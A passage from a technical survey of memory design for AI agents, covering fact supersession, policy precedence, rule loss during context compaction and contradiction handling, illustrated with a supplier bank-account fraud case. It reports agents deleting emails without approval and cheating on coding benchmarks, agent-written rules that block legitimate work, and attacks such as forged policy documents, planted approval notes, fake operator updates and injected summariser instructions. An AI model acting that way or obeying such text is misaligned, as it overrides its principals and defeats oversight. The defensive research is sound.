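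Yadav's system, MemStrata, compares structured keys instead. It splits a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as Halden, bank account and 4417, and uses the subject and relation as the key. When a new statement arrives, the system looks for an active record with the same key and decides what to do without using a language model. If there is no such record, it stores the statement as a new fact. If the record has the same value, it treats the statement as a repeat. If the value differs, it closes the old record, links it to the new one and makes the new one active.

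Yadav tested this on 90 pairs of statements about software, each identical except for one changed value. The table shows the results when a 7-billion-parameter model had to answer.

| What changed | Outdated answers, similarity search | Outdated answers, MemStrata | Correct, similarity search | Correct, MemStrata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and similar code details | 40% | 3% | 63% | 93% |
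| Configuration values | 35% | 0% | 65% | 100% |
| Package versions | 15% | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Programming interfaces | 35% | 0% | 65% | 95% |

Similarity search did best on package versions, probably because the model could guess that the higher number was newer. When the model could decline to answer, the gap widened because it often declined with similarity search, which scored 20–43% against MemStrata's 95–100%. Turning off supersession reduced MemStrata's average accuracy on these tests from 99% to 33%, about the same as similarity search, so supersession accounts for the gain.

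Supersession reduced accuracy little or not at all on facts that never changed. MemStrata correctly answered 82% of questions about a software project, compared with 86% for similarity search, and both scored 30% on long conversations. A version that also merged similar records scored only 62% and 13%, so a store should retire contradicted records without merging all similar ones.

The system's own vendor produced these results, using sentences written to fit the system's format. MemStrata extracted about 97% of the changes from those sentences but only about 44% from messier text. Yadav left the second figure out of the main results because the messier test set had flaws. The near-zero error rate therefore applies to changes that the system can convert to its format.

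### Missed and false matches

Deng and Sinchaisri examined the effect of wrong keys. Their main test simulated a personal memory of meetings, rooms, deadlines and similar facts, most of which had changed at least once. None of the 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value when the keys were correct, but 70.3% did when the store ignored the keys.

They then introduced two kinds of error. In a missed match, two versions of a fact get different keys, so both stay active. In a false match, a statement gets the key of a different fact and retires a value that is still correct.

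| Share of statements with the error | Missed matches: outdated value in the prompt | False matches: current value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 22.5% |

At each error rate, the two kinds of error reduced the share of fully correct prompts by similar amounts. A false match is harder to notice, though, because it removes the right value and leaves no sign of it in the prompt. After a missed match, the prompt still contains two values.

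This difference made language models worse at assigning keys than a simple rule. On 1,268 reworded messages, the rule missed 245 keys but never assigned a wrong one. Four language models missed only 5 to 25 keys but put 13 to 93 messages under the wrong fact, most often by filing a room under a meeting time. The rule produced clean prompts 78.1% of the time, and the models 56.0% to 64.4%. When a system can't determine whether two records match, it should therefore keep both.

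Keys can also be too broad or too narrow. If Halden has one account for euros and another for dollars, the key "Halden, bank account" would let a record of one replace a record of the other. Adding the invoice number would make the key too narrow, because a new account would never replace an earlier one. When Deng and Sinchaisri filed two different regular meetings with the same person under one key, the current value survived only half the time.

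Retrieval can also miss the current value when newer records use a different name for the same entity. On StaleBench, exact name matching put the current value first 97.2% of the time when every statement gave the full name, but only 16.9% when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Matching similar spellings raised this to 71.4%, and a list of known aliases raised it to 77.6%. It reached 91.2% when the alias list also replaced similarity search for identifying the subject of the question. A purchasing system could avoid much of this problem by using supplier numbers as keys.

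Ordinary conversation has no such numbers or fixed list of properties. Deng and Sinchaisri tested 32 questions about changed facts from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chats with an assistant. Their best methods gave the old and new statements the same key in only 2 cases. Showing the model the existing keys helped it reach that level, but also raised the share of keys it reused across unrelated questions from 4% to 29%. Supersession therefore suits registers and settings much better than casual remarks.

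### Validity intervals

If each new record simply replaces the old one on arrival, the store shows only when its answer changed. Each record also needs a true-time interval, which shows when the fact itself held, alongside its stored-time interval. Suppose finance confirms by phone on 12 June that Halden moved to 9902 on 1 June. Apart from the unconfirmed email, the store would then look like this.

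| Account | True from | True until | Stored | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4417 | March or earlier | No known end | March | 12 June |
| 4417 | March or earlier | 1 June | 12 June | Still active |
| 9902 | 1 June | No known end | 12 June | Still active |

The system keeps the original row and adds a corrected one. An auditor can then see from the active rows that the right account on 5 June was 9902, and from the rows stored by that date that the assistant had 4417 on record. A payment to 4417 that day went to the wrong account, although the assistant followed its records.

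A temporal knowledge graph stores facts as dated links between entities, such as a company and its bank account. Graphiti, the open-source engine behind the memory service Zep, marks a contradicted link as invalid instead of deleting it. In Murshed's test on 150 facts, Graphiti invalidated 157 links for 179 changes, but its default search did not use these marks, so it returned invalid links along with valid ones. The current value came first only 34.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% for plain similarity search. Ranking valid links first increased this to 83.3% and raised the share of correct answers from 59.3% to 89.3%.

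Murshed found that an older release of mem0 compared new statements with existing memories and updated those memories, but version 2.0.11 no longer did this when saving conversations. It turned 329 statements into 857 memories without updating any. Developers should therefore check that their installed version records changes and applies them during retrieval.

### Expiry dates and live checks

Many facts stop being true without a new record to replace them. A store can handle some of these cases by giving each type of fact its own expiry rule, as in this illustration.

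| Type of fact | When it expires | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Never | None |
| Meeting room | When the meeting ends | Calendar |
| Package version in a project | At the next upgrade | Project files |
| Supplier's bank account | Rarely, and without warning | Supplier register, with a phone call for any change |
| Temporary arrangement | On its stated end date | Whoever agreed to it, if no end date is known |

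For facts that change without warning, the time limit can depend on how costly a mistake would be. If an account changes on average once every M years, the chance that it still holds after t years is e^(−t/M). To keep that chance at or above p, the system has to check again after

t = M · ln(1/p)

If M is 10 years, a 90% standard allows about 13 months between checks, and a 99% standard allows about 37 days. Checking before every large payment may be worth the small delay.

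An expired record needs checking but isn't necessarily wrong. After 37 days without confirmation, 4417 is still 99% likely to be right under these assumptions, so deleting it would probably discard a correct number. The system can keep the number, show when someone last confirmed it and block its use for payments until the next check.

Checking a live system is often better than estimating a record's age, because it gives the assistant the current value. Kwon's access agents obeyed a wrong clearance record in memory but made no wrong grants when they also had a reliable directory. A live system can also be out of date, though. If Halden has changed banks and nobody has updated the register, the register will still show 4417 however often the assistant checks it. The phone call that the finance administrator requires can catch such a change.

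### Changes that nobody states

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies facts that later events make obsolete without anyone correcting them. In one example, a user says that he cycles to work every day and months later mentions breaking his leg. The later message doesn't contradict the earlier one, but the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling that week.

The benchmark has 400 such cases, placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, with three types of question about each. The first is whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, for example by requesting a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third requests something that depends on the change without mentioning it, such as a commuting plan for the week. The best model tested got 55.2% right overall. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have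 since surpassed, so current systems may do better.

Key-based supersession can't detect that the broken leg affects the commute, because the two have different keys. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that looks for affected memories whenever it saves a new one. In the purchasing example, news that Halden has merged with another company should prompt a check of its bank account even if the announcement doesn't mention payments.

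### Hard cases for newest-wins

A newest-wins rule always picks the latest record about a fact. The cases here concern claims about the world; whether a newer instruction overrides an older one depends on who issued it.

If the Halden email is fraudulent, it is a late false report, and sorting by time can't expose it because it has both the latest arrival and the latest date. Supersession would also remove 4417 from the results, leaving the model with one number and no sign of a dispute. In Singh's simulation, a single false report defeated newest-wins every time but did not defeat the channel cap. A store can reduce this risk by saving a low-tier report as a pending claim that can't retire a higher-tier record.

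An honest report can also arrive late, as when someone scans an old invoice in June. Murshed simulated this by having an outdated version of a fact arrive after the current one. When this happened to 10% of facts, a store that always kept the latest arrival put the current value first 87.5% of the time, down from 97.2%. When it happened to 50% of facts, the rate was 48.6%. A store that replaced a record only with one that had a later date stayed at 97.2%.

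Importing an old mail archive can mix up the arrival order of its contents. Murshed tested this by scrambling either the arrival order or the dates and measuring how often the current value came first.

| Method | Both correct | Arrival order scrambled | Dates scrambled | Both scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest arrival | 97.2% | 47.2% | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| Replace only with a later date | 97.2% | 97.2% | 48.8% | 45.0% |
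| Keep everything, sort top two by date | 92.5% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 44.9% |

Each method depends on one kind of order and fails when that order is wrong. Deng and Sinchaisri also found that clean retrieval fell from 87.7% to 74.7% when 30% of their fact histories arrived out of order. Sorting by the dates in the messages restored it completely.

Dates can be unreliable. An import may stamp every record with the day of the import, and a fraudster can write any date in an email. The system should therefore store the date it logged separately from any date claimed in the text, and trust the claimed date no more than the rest of the message.

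A temporary exception needs an end date. Suppose Halden asks to receive payments into an account ending in 6120 during August, while its bank changes systems, and finance confirms this. Under a newest-wins rule, the agent would retire 4417 and keep paying into 6120 in September. With a true-time interval, 6120 applies from 1 to 31 August and 4417 applies again afterwards, so the store has to treat 4417 as suspended rather than replaced. It also has to treat the cyclist's riding as suspended, because he may ride again once his leg has healed.

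Answering questions about the past can require records that ordinary searches should leave out. If someone asks in July which account the company used for Halden in April, a newest-wins rule may return 9902 instead of the correct answer, 4417. A store that overwrote 4417 no longer has that answer. The system should identify the date the question refers to and search for records that were true then. StaleBench covers only current values, and Yadav didn't test questions about the past, so good scores on these tests don't show that a memory can answer such questions.

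### Undoing a wrong supersession

Keeping old records makes mistakes reversible and need not reduce accuracy. On StaleBench, with good name matching, marking old records as invalid put the current value first 97.2% of the time, the same as overwriting them, but left 995 records in the store instead of 467. With similarity-based matching, marking them as invalid put the current value first 82.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for overwriting.

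The old account number alone isn't enough to reverse a mistake. The store also needs the history around it.

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Original text, source and trust tier of the old record | To restore the evidence as well as the number |
| True and stored dates from before the change | To reopen the correct period |
| Link to the replacement, with the key and rule that matched the two | To find other records that the same error retired |
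| Every later report about the fact, including repeats | To work out the current value again |
| Summaries, payments and other actions based on the replacement | To correct whatever the error affected |

Suppose the assistant accepts 9902 on 10 June. On 18 June, finance confirms that Halden has moved from 4417 to an account ending in 5530. On 20 June, finance learns that the 9902 email was a fraud. The system should then remove 9902 and reapply the remaining reports according to their true dates, which leaves 5530 as the current account. Just reversing the 10 June change would restore 4417, which is now out of date. The system should also withdraw the summary of the fraudulent email and alert finance to any payment made to 9902, since correcting the memory won't recover the money.

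Keeping a complete history can conflict with a person's wish to erase information. Deng and Sinchaisri point out that removing a fact from search results doesn't delete it, and that their own memory system doesn't fully delete facts. A store that keeps superseded records therefore needs a separate deletion process that also covers its history and any summaries based on the deleted record.

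## Policy precedence: which stored rules prevail

A policy memory is a stored rule about what the assistant must or must not do. Record A in the Halden store, the finance administrator's rule about confirming changed accounts by phone, is an example. The assistant must follow it because the administrator has authority over payments. Emails about Halden cannot disprove the rule, however many there are, because it is not a claim about Halden or its bank.

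Evidence can show whether the administrator issued the rule, whether it is still in force and whether it covers the payment. It can also give the administrator a reason to change the rule. But even if fifty suppliers wrote that phone checks were unnecessary, the assistant would still have to wait for the call. Storing a rule ten times does not make it more binding than storing it once.

### Policies, preferences, lessons and facts about policies

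Several kinds of record can tell an agent what to do, and they differ in what gives them force.

| Kind of record | Example | Why the assistant acts on it | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A changed supplier account counts only after finance confirms it by phone | The issuer has authority over payments | The issuer or a higher authority |
| User preference | "Show me every payment over €5,000 before you send it" | The user may direct the assistant within company policy | The user |
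| Lesson from experience | Halden's invoices clear faster with the order number in the reference field | It has worked before | New results |
| Fact about a policy | "Legal approved this clause" | Evidence suggests that it is true | Evidence about what legal did |

An assistant can easily mistake a fact about a policy for a policy. "Legal approved this clause" is a claim about what the legal department did, and it may be false or refer to an earlier draft. The assistant should check it against legal's own records, as it would check any other claim. A mistake can be serious because such a record usually lifts a restriction, as Kwon's false record of Alice's admin role did.

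Consolidation can also turn one kind of record into another. If a user once asks the assistant to skip a confirmation, the system may summarize this as "the user doesn't want confirmations." In Xu and colleagues' tests, hostile outside content gained authority in a similar way. To prevent this, the system can save each record's kind and issuer in separate fields when it writes the record, so that later rewording can't turn a lesson or remark into a policy.

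### Authority, specificity and date

Lawyers have long used three principles to settle conflicts between rules. A rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority, a specific rule over a general one, and a later rule over an earlier one. An agent can use the same principles, but it first has to ignore any rule that is no longer in force or doesn't cover the action. It should then check whether the remaining rules conflict. If the finance director requires two approvals for a payment and the purchasing manager requires three, getting three satisfies both.

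When the agent can't satisfy both rules, it compares their authority first. It considers specificity only if the rules have equal authority, and date only if neither rule is more specific. Suppose the assistant has a Halden invoice for €12,000 and finds these two rules.

| Issued by | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | January | Get two approvals for any payment over €10,000 |
| Purchasing manager | March | Pay Halden's invoices on one approval, without asking for a second |

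The manager's rule is more specific and more recent, but the director has more authority over payments. Authority takes precedence over specificity and recency, so the assistant needs two approvals. If the director had issued both rules, the March rule would be an exception to the January one, and a single approval would be enough.

If the director did issue both and announces in May that every payment over €10,000 needs three approvals, the assistant would still need only one approval under the Halden rule. The May rule is later, but the Halden rule is more specific, and specificity comes before date. However, the director may have meant to end all exceptions. The assistant can't tell from the order of principles, so it should ask before paying. The company can avoid this question by requiring every new policy to list the exceptions it keeps or ends.

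Authority also depends on the subject. The finance director outranks the head of IT on payments but not on which software the assistant may install. A system needs a table of who may make rules about what, because a single ranking of people would give some of them too much power.

### How deployed systems rank instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". In its 2025 editions, OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and then default guidelines, which developers and users can change. Instructions in tool outputs, web pages and quoted documents have no authority by default.

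The ranking works only if the model follows it. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained language models to give different levels of trust to instructions from the system prompt, the user and tools, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) point out that this training addresses conflicts within one session, while a memory can lose its trust label between sessions. A defence they tested, which labels data by trust level, lost the label in 101 of 110 cases when an agent saved a document and retrieved it in a later session.

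Claude Code reads instructions from text files named CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's 2025 documentation describes separate files for an organisation, a project and an individual user, with the organisation's file at the top. Claude Code loads these files when a session starts, rather than searching for the ones that resemble the request. The model reads them as text, so loading a rule doesn't guarantee that it will be followed.

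### Strict order and score bonuses

A developer might instead keep one ranking for all records and add a bonus to every policy's score, but even a large bonus can be too small. For example, if the score is the sum of relevance and recency, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a policy with a 1-point bonus can still rank below a newer, more relevant record.

| Record | Relevance | Recency | Bonus | Total |
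|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (email giving 9902) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| E (summary of the email) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| F (web page quoting the email) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.7 |
| A (finance administrator's rule) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With k = 3, the model receives three copies of the 9902 claim but not the rule. Record A would need a bonus of more than 1.7 to reach the top three here. It would need more than 2 to outrank every other kind of record in any store, because relevance and recency can add up to 2. If the formula also counted importance, it would need more than 3.

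A bonus that large puts every policy above every fact. In a store with a dozen policies, the model would receive three policies and no account number, and those three might not include the policy on changed accounts. It is better to select policies separately and fill the remaining places with the highest-ranked other records.

RECAP, a system described in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar division when it shortens a coding agent's history. It keeps every user message and the latest edit to each modified file, even if these alone exceed the space available. It then ranks the rest of the history by how much attention the model gave it earlier and by how many file names, function names and other identifiers it shares with the new request. On 106 coding tasks, RECAP roughly halved the history in each call,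 with results of comparable quality. It keeps user messages whether or not they contain rules, but a policy that the agent read in a document would be ranked with the rest of the history.

The same problem arises when a model or program has to choose between two conflicting rules. If a finance rule requires a phone call and a colleague writes "skip the phone call this time, it's urgent", a scoring system gives the message credit for being recent and closely matching the task. Under strict precedence, the assistant ignores the score and checks whether the colleague is allowed to waive the rule.

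### Loading, retrieving and enforcing rules

A policy often governs a class of actions, so it may share few words with any one request, and similarity search can miss it. Three designs avoid this problem.

| Design | When the rule applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always load every policy | From the start of the session | Takes up context and relies on the model to comply |
| Retrieve policies by type of action | Just before the agent acts | Misses rules with a wrong or missing tag |
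| Enforce policies in code | When the agent calls a tool | Works only for conditions that a program can test |

Always loading every rule is the simplest design and works well for a small set. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) placed one relevant rule among 15 unrelated ones and found no violations in 60 runs on three models. A typical rule in those tests took about 47 tokens, so 20 rules of that length would take about 940 tokens and 1,000 would take about 47,000. With 1,000 rules, the model would also have to find the relevant one among them. A large company may therefore need to always load a few general rules and retrieve the rest.

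A system can retrieve rules by action if an administrator tags each policy with the actions it governs, such as paying, sending or deleting. When the assistant prepares a payment, the system looks up all policies tagged "payment", without using similarity, and shows them to the model before the payment goes through. The lookup has to happen at the moment of action because a request such as "clear Halden's outstanding items" may not reveal that a payment will follow.

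Tags can still miss actions that lead indirectly to the same result. If the assistant changes Halden's account in the supplier register and another program pays from the register that night, the assistant never makes a payment itself. The rule therefore also needs a tag for changes to supplier details.

If code enforced the rule, the payment tool would compare the account number with the last one finance confirmed and refuse any other. The model could not break the rule even if it forgot or misread it. The checks built by Louck and by Xu and colleagues work this way, refusing sensitive actions based on untrusted records. Such a program still depends on correct inputs, so a forged phone confirmation would get through. It also needs its own store from which to read the rule. Chen notes that existing enforcement designs tend to assume the rule is still present when the agent acts.

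Many rules are too vague for code to enforce. A program can check for a recorded phone call but can't easily check whether a letter to Halden is "professional in tone". Even when code enforces a rule, the rule should also be included in the model's context, so that the model can arrange the phone call early instead of having the payment refused at the last step.

### Losing rules during compaction

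A rule in the model's context can be lost before the agent needs it. When a long session fills the context, most agent systems have a model summarise the work so far and then continue from the summary alone. This process, called compaction, can happen many times during one task.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent still follows a user's instruction after its context is compacted. Their test followed a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction and a short message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

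The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent broke it by deleting emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Repetition may not have prevented every deletion because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

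Chen tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while the full text was in its context. After one round of compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received any rule. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted as the agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

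The loss also depended on where the rule had been.

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User's instruction | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool output | 33 points |

The system message was safe because the software excluded it from the summarising. The figure for memory entries matters most here because it means a system can retrieve the right policy at the start of a session and lose it before the session ends. Record A would be especially vulnerable. In Chen's tests, violations of company-specific rules rose by 50 points, while violations of norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6.

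Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which probably made the loss worse. When the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used longer tasks and ordinary summaries. Their agents had to rebuild a program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so they may account for many of the later summaries and some of the apparent rise in omissions.

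These losses did not cause the cheating, because the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead have caused the losses, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions. The next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped 6.2% of instructions about what to build, 35.9% about how to work and 36.8% about what to leave alone. An agent can often tell from its files what it was building, but a ban on touching a file may exist only in the conversation.

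The 81% is far higher than the 17% that Wang and colleagues report for their main tests, which were harder than most real sessions. They inserted rules into histories of about 100,000 tokens, some made by joining more than a hundred unrelated conversations. The best compactor kept 28.6% of rules in single coding tasks where the rules were present from the start. The real sessions also contained many instructions about what to build, which summaries usually keep. The rate for process instructions and prohibitions, about 64%, is therefore a better guide to how often summaries would keep policies in such sessions.

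*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) attributes such losses to compaction because the system selects what to keep before the next request arrives and can't reverse the decision. A rule about changed accounts looks irrelevant while the purchasing assistant is sorting mail. It becomes essential when someone asks for a payment, but by then the original text is gone.

The remedy is to keep rules out of the summary and add them back word for word after each compaction. Chen calls this pinning, and it reduced violations to zero on all seven models in the main tests. The agents still completed 99% of 84 permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was simply in the context. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the user's constraints and append them to the summary, and this preserved more than 90% of them. Improving the summariser's instructions helped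 less. On histories made by joining many conversations, a prompt that specifically asked for constraints preserved less than 40% of them, compared with 90.3% for the extractor.

Pinning also protects against text meant to influence the summary. In one of Chen's tests, a document the agent had read contained an instruction for the summariser to leave out the company rules. GLM-5.1's violation rate rose from 0% under ordinary compaction to 22% with this instruction, and pinning brought it back to zero.

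### Outdated policies

Suppose finance starts using a bank-verification service in April and stops making phone calls, but nobody updates record A. Record A still applies, because a policy stays in force until its end date passes or someone with the authority withdraws it. A colleague's message that "finance doesn't do those calls any more" may be true and gives the assistant a reason to ask the finance administrator, but it doesn't change the policy, so the assistant must still follow it.

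When the administrator issues a new rule, it should include the reference number of the rule it replaces. If the system matched rules by similarity instead, a new rule about customer refunds might retire the rule about supplier payments.

### Forged policies

Strict precedence makes forging a policy more rewarding, because a false policy at the top of the order overrides everything below it. Ahad and colleagues placed documents written to look like compliance policies in a memory shared by three agents. In 59 of 65 valid cases, the agents cited the document to justify including data they should have left out, and then included it. Storing each document's trust label in the memory database, so that the label lasted between sessions, blocked 107 of 110 attacks.

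Policy rewriting was also one of four kinds of attack in a study of 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks by Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, the Regina researcher explains that some attacks, especially slow drift and backdoors that wait for a trigger, looked normal for much of an interaction before becoming apparent. The article gives no separate figures for policy rewriting, such as how often it succeeded.

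The article's example is a planted note that reads "Requests from this person have already been approved". Nothing happens until that person makes a request, so a security test that stops after the agent saves the note would find nothing wrong. A useful test has to continue until the agent takes an action that the false policy governs.

Pinning the real rule doesn't fully prevent violations. When Chen added a fake operator update to the recent conversation that claimed to replace the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the real rule as one that no conversation could override only reduced them to 10%. An attacker can imitate any authority that appears as text in the context, and Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for changing rules. For the purchasing assistant, this could be a settings page that only the finance administrator can open, and the software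 would ignore policy changes made any other way.

### Emergency exceptions

Suppose Halden's bank fails on a Friday and Halden really has moved to 9902. Halden won't release an urgent shipment without payment, and nobody can reach it by phone. If the finance administrator uses the settings page to authorise one payment of €12,000 to 9902, the assistant should make it, because the exception has the same authority as record A and is more specific and more recent.

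The same words in an email from the warehouse manager would not be enough, because the manager has no authority over the rule. Fraudsters often claim an emergency, so urgency can't count in favour of an exception. The company should name a deputy in advance to approve exceptions when the administrator is away. If the payment tool enforces the phone check in code, it needs a way to accept these approvals. Otherwise staff may pay through the bank's website, where the assistant's safeguards don't apply.

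The exception should expire once the assistant has made the payment, and the assistant should note in the payment record that it relied on an exception. Without that note, consolidation might later turn a single emergency payment, "paid Halden at 9902 without a phone call", into a standing rule that nobody issued, "Halden doesn't need a phone call".

### Rules the agent writes for itself

Some agents write rules after a failure. If the purchasing assistant pays a fraudulent account, it might save the rule "never pay an account number that appears in an email". This would prevent the same fraud, but it would also block nearly every legitimate payment, since suppliers usually send invoices by email.

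*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this kind of learning. The attacker exposes a self-learning defence to a genuinely harmful event, and the defence responds by writing a faulty policy. The policy still blocks the original attack but also causes a lasting loss of service. The attacker never writes to the memory, so a check on who wrote the policy would find only the defence.

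A rule the agent wrote is a lesson from experience, however firmly it is worded, and should rank below instructions from users and administrators. The system can let such a rule add a temporary check, such as asking the user before paying, but should not let it remove a restriction. The rule needs approval from someone with authority over the subject before it becomes a policy. For a payment rule, that person should first see which past payments it would have blocked.

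### Can strict precedence entrench bad rules?

Under strict precedence, evidence can't outweigh a policy, so a bad policy may go on doing harm long after everyone who uses it knows it is bad. The assistant will apply it thousands of times without the discretion an experienced clerk might use, and the person who issued it may have left the company. If policies get a score bonus instead, strong evidence can still prevail over a poor rule.

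It also allows a well-worded email to override a good rule, since a similarity score doesn't measure whether a rule is good. It is better to make rules easier to change through the people responsible for them. Each policy should have a review date and a current owner, and ownership should pass to someone else when that person leaves. A permission can lapse on its review date, but a prohibition should stay in force while the system reminds the owner. Otherwise, a missed reminder could remove a safeguard.

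Recorded overrides give the owner evidence of how the rule works. If finance approved exceptions to the phone check for 30 of 40 changed accounts in a year and later found no fraud among those 30, the rule may be too broad. If the phone check caught two frauds among the other ten, the owner might keep it for new suppliers and use the verification service for the rest. The assistant can collect these figures and suggest the change, but the owner has to make it.

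Owners may still ignore the reminders, and some bad rules suit the people who issued them. The company then needs someone above the owner to whom users can appeal. Otherwise, the assistant will keep following the bad rule, as employees would have to in the same situation.

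## Surfacing contradictory evidence

Ranking sources by authority can resolve a conflict between two policies, but it can't establish which of two account numbers is right. If records still disagree after the system has weighed their origins, trust tiers and dates, the system can silently choose one or surface the conflict by showing it to the model or the user. To surface a conflict, it must first find both records and check that they actually contradict each other.

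### Real and apparent contradictions

Two statements contradict each other if they can't both be true of the same thing, at the same time and in the same respect. Many records that seem to conflict turn out to be compatible once someone adds a missing detail.

| Difference | Example | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Halden used 4417 in May and 9902 in July | The dates |
| Scope | Halden takes euros in one account and dollars in another | The currency |
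| Opinion | One buyer finds Halden reliable, another finds it slow | Who holds each view |
| Identity | Two companies called Halden have different accounts | The full names |

The detail that resolves a contradiction has to come from the evidence. If a model sees 4417 in an old record and 9902 in a new one and assumes that Halden changed banks, it has dismissed the contradiction without finding out whether the change happened.

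### The CONFLICTS taxonomy

*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements by the kind of answer they call for. Its dataset, CONFLICTS, has 458 questions, with about nine web results each on average. Two annotators labelled every question separately, then resolved their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

| Type | Questions | Example | A good answer |
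|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Sources say the Titanic sailed in "April 1912" or on 10 April 1912 | States the answer without expressing doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | The "biggest" airport differs by land area and by passenger numbers | Combines the answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Sources disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describes the disagreement neutrally |
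| Outdated information | 62 | Sources count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Gives the latest figure and may mention older ones |
| Misinformation | 5 | One source gives the date of a series' last episode as its release date | Gives the correct date and ignores the false one |

Differences in scope or identity count as complementary information. The annotators separated this type from a real conflict by considering whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources.

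The Halden case doesn't fit the taxonomy well. Either the June email is genuine and 4417 is outdated, or the email is a fraud and 9902 is misinformation. On 10 June the assistant doesn't know which type of conflict it has, so it needs another category for unresolved disputes. CONFLICTS also has only five cases of misinformation, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages lower, a filter that an agent's memory may lack.

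### Retrieving the opposing record

A system can't detect the Halden dispute if its search returns only the email, the summary and the web page, which all give 9902. It therefore needs a second search for conflicting values of the same attribute.

If the store uses structured keys, the system can look up every value under "Halden, bank account", including pending reports and recently retired values. Without keys, it can repeat the original search but exclude every record containing 9902. In the Halden store, this would leave the user's remark, the register and the administrator's rule. Searching for "records that contradict 9902" would probably work less well, because similarity search hardly distinguishes a contradiction from a paraphrase.

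The system can then reserve one of the k places for the strongest contradictory record. A quota for a second origin isn't enough, since the second origin might give the same number as the first. The system should judge strength by trust tier and independent support, because ranking by similarity to the question left the contradictory record out. With k at 3, the register would take the reserved place. If the second search finds no relevant contradictory record, the place can go to the next record in the ordinary ranking.

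### MemConflict

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memory systems find the right record when others compete with it. It simulates 12 users, each with about 52 conversations over four years, and asks roughly 124 questions per user. Some facts change over time, such as a user's job. Others, such as a birthplace, can't change, but a later conversation contradicts them. A third group depends on circumstances, such as a preference for coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. The conversations also include similar facts about other people in the user's life.

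| System | Changed facts: correct | Contradicted facts: correct | Contradicted facts: conflict recognised | Facts that depend on circumstances: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36% | 26% | 25% | 71% |
| LangMem | 50% | 19% | 21% | 16% |
| Letta | 40% | 22% | 20% | 84% |
| MemOS | 38% | 44% | 24% | 84% |
| Mem0 | 12% | 19% | 15% | 77% |
| Memobase | 41% | 42% | 7% | 24% |

LangMem did best on changed facts but tied for last on contradicted ones, as expected from a system that tends to accept the latest statement. Memobase gave the correct value for 42% of contradicted facts but detected the conflict in only 7% of cases, so a system can answer correctly without detecting the conflict.

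Most wrong answers came from retrieval failures. For contradicted facts, the first three results included the record with the right answer only 29% to 57% of the time. For changed facts, however, LangMem retrieved the right record 78% of the time but answered correctly only 50% of the time.

Retrieving more records helped some systems. When Tao and colleagues raised the number retrieved from two to five, Letta's average rate of finding the right record rose from 52% to 73%. Memobase's rate for facts that depend on circumstances didn't change, perhaps because it had lost the circumstances when it stored the facts. All six systems did worse when 20 to 25 conversations separated the competing records than when 5 to 10 did.

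The scores for contradicted facts need some caution. The benchmark counts the first birthplace stated as true and the later one as false. A real assistant might do better to ask the user which is right, but it would get no credit for accuracy. Twelve simulated users also can't represent the ways real people contradict themselves.

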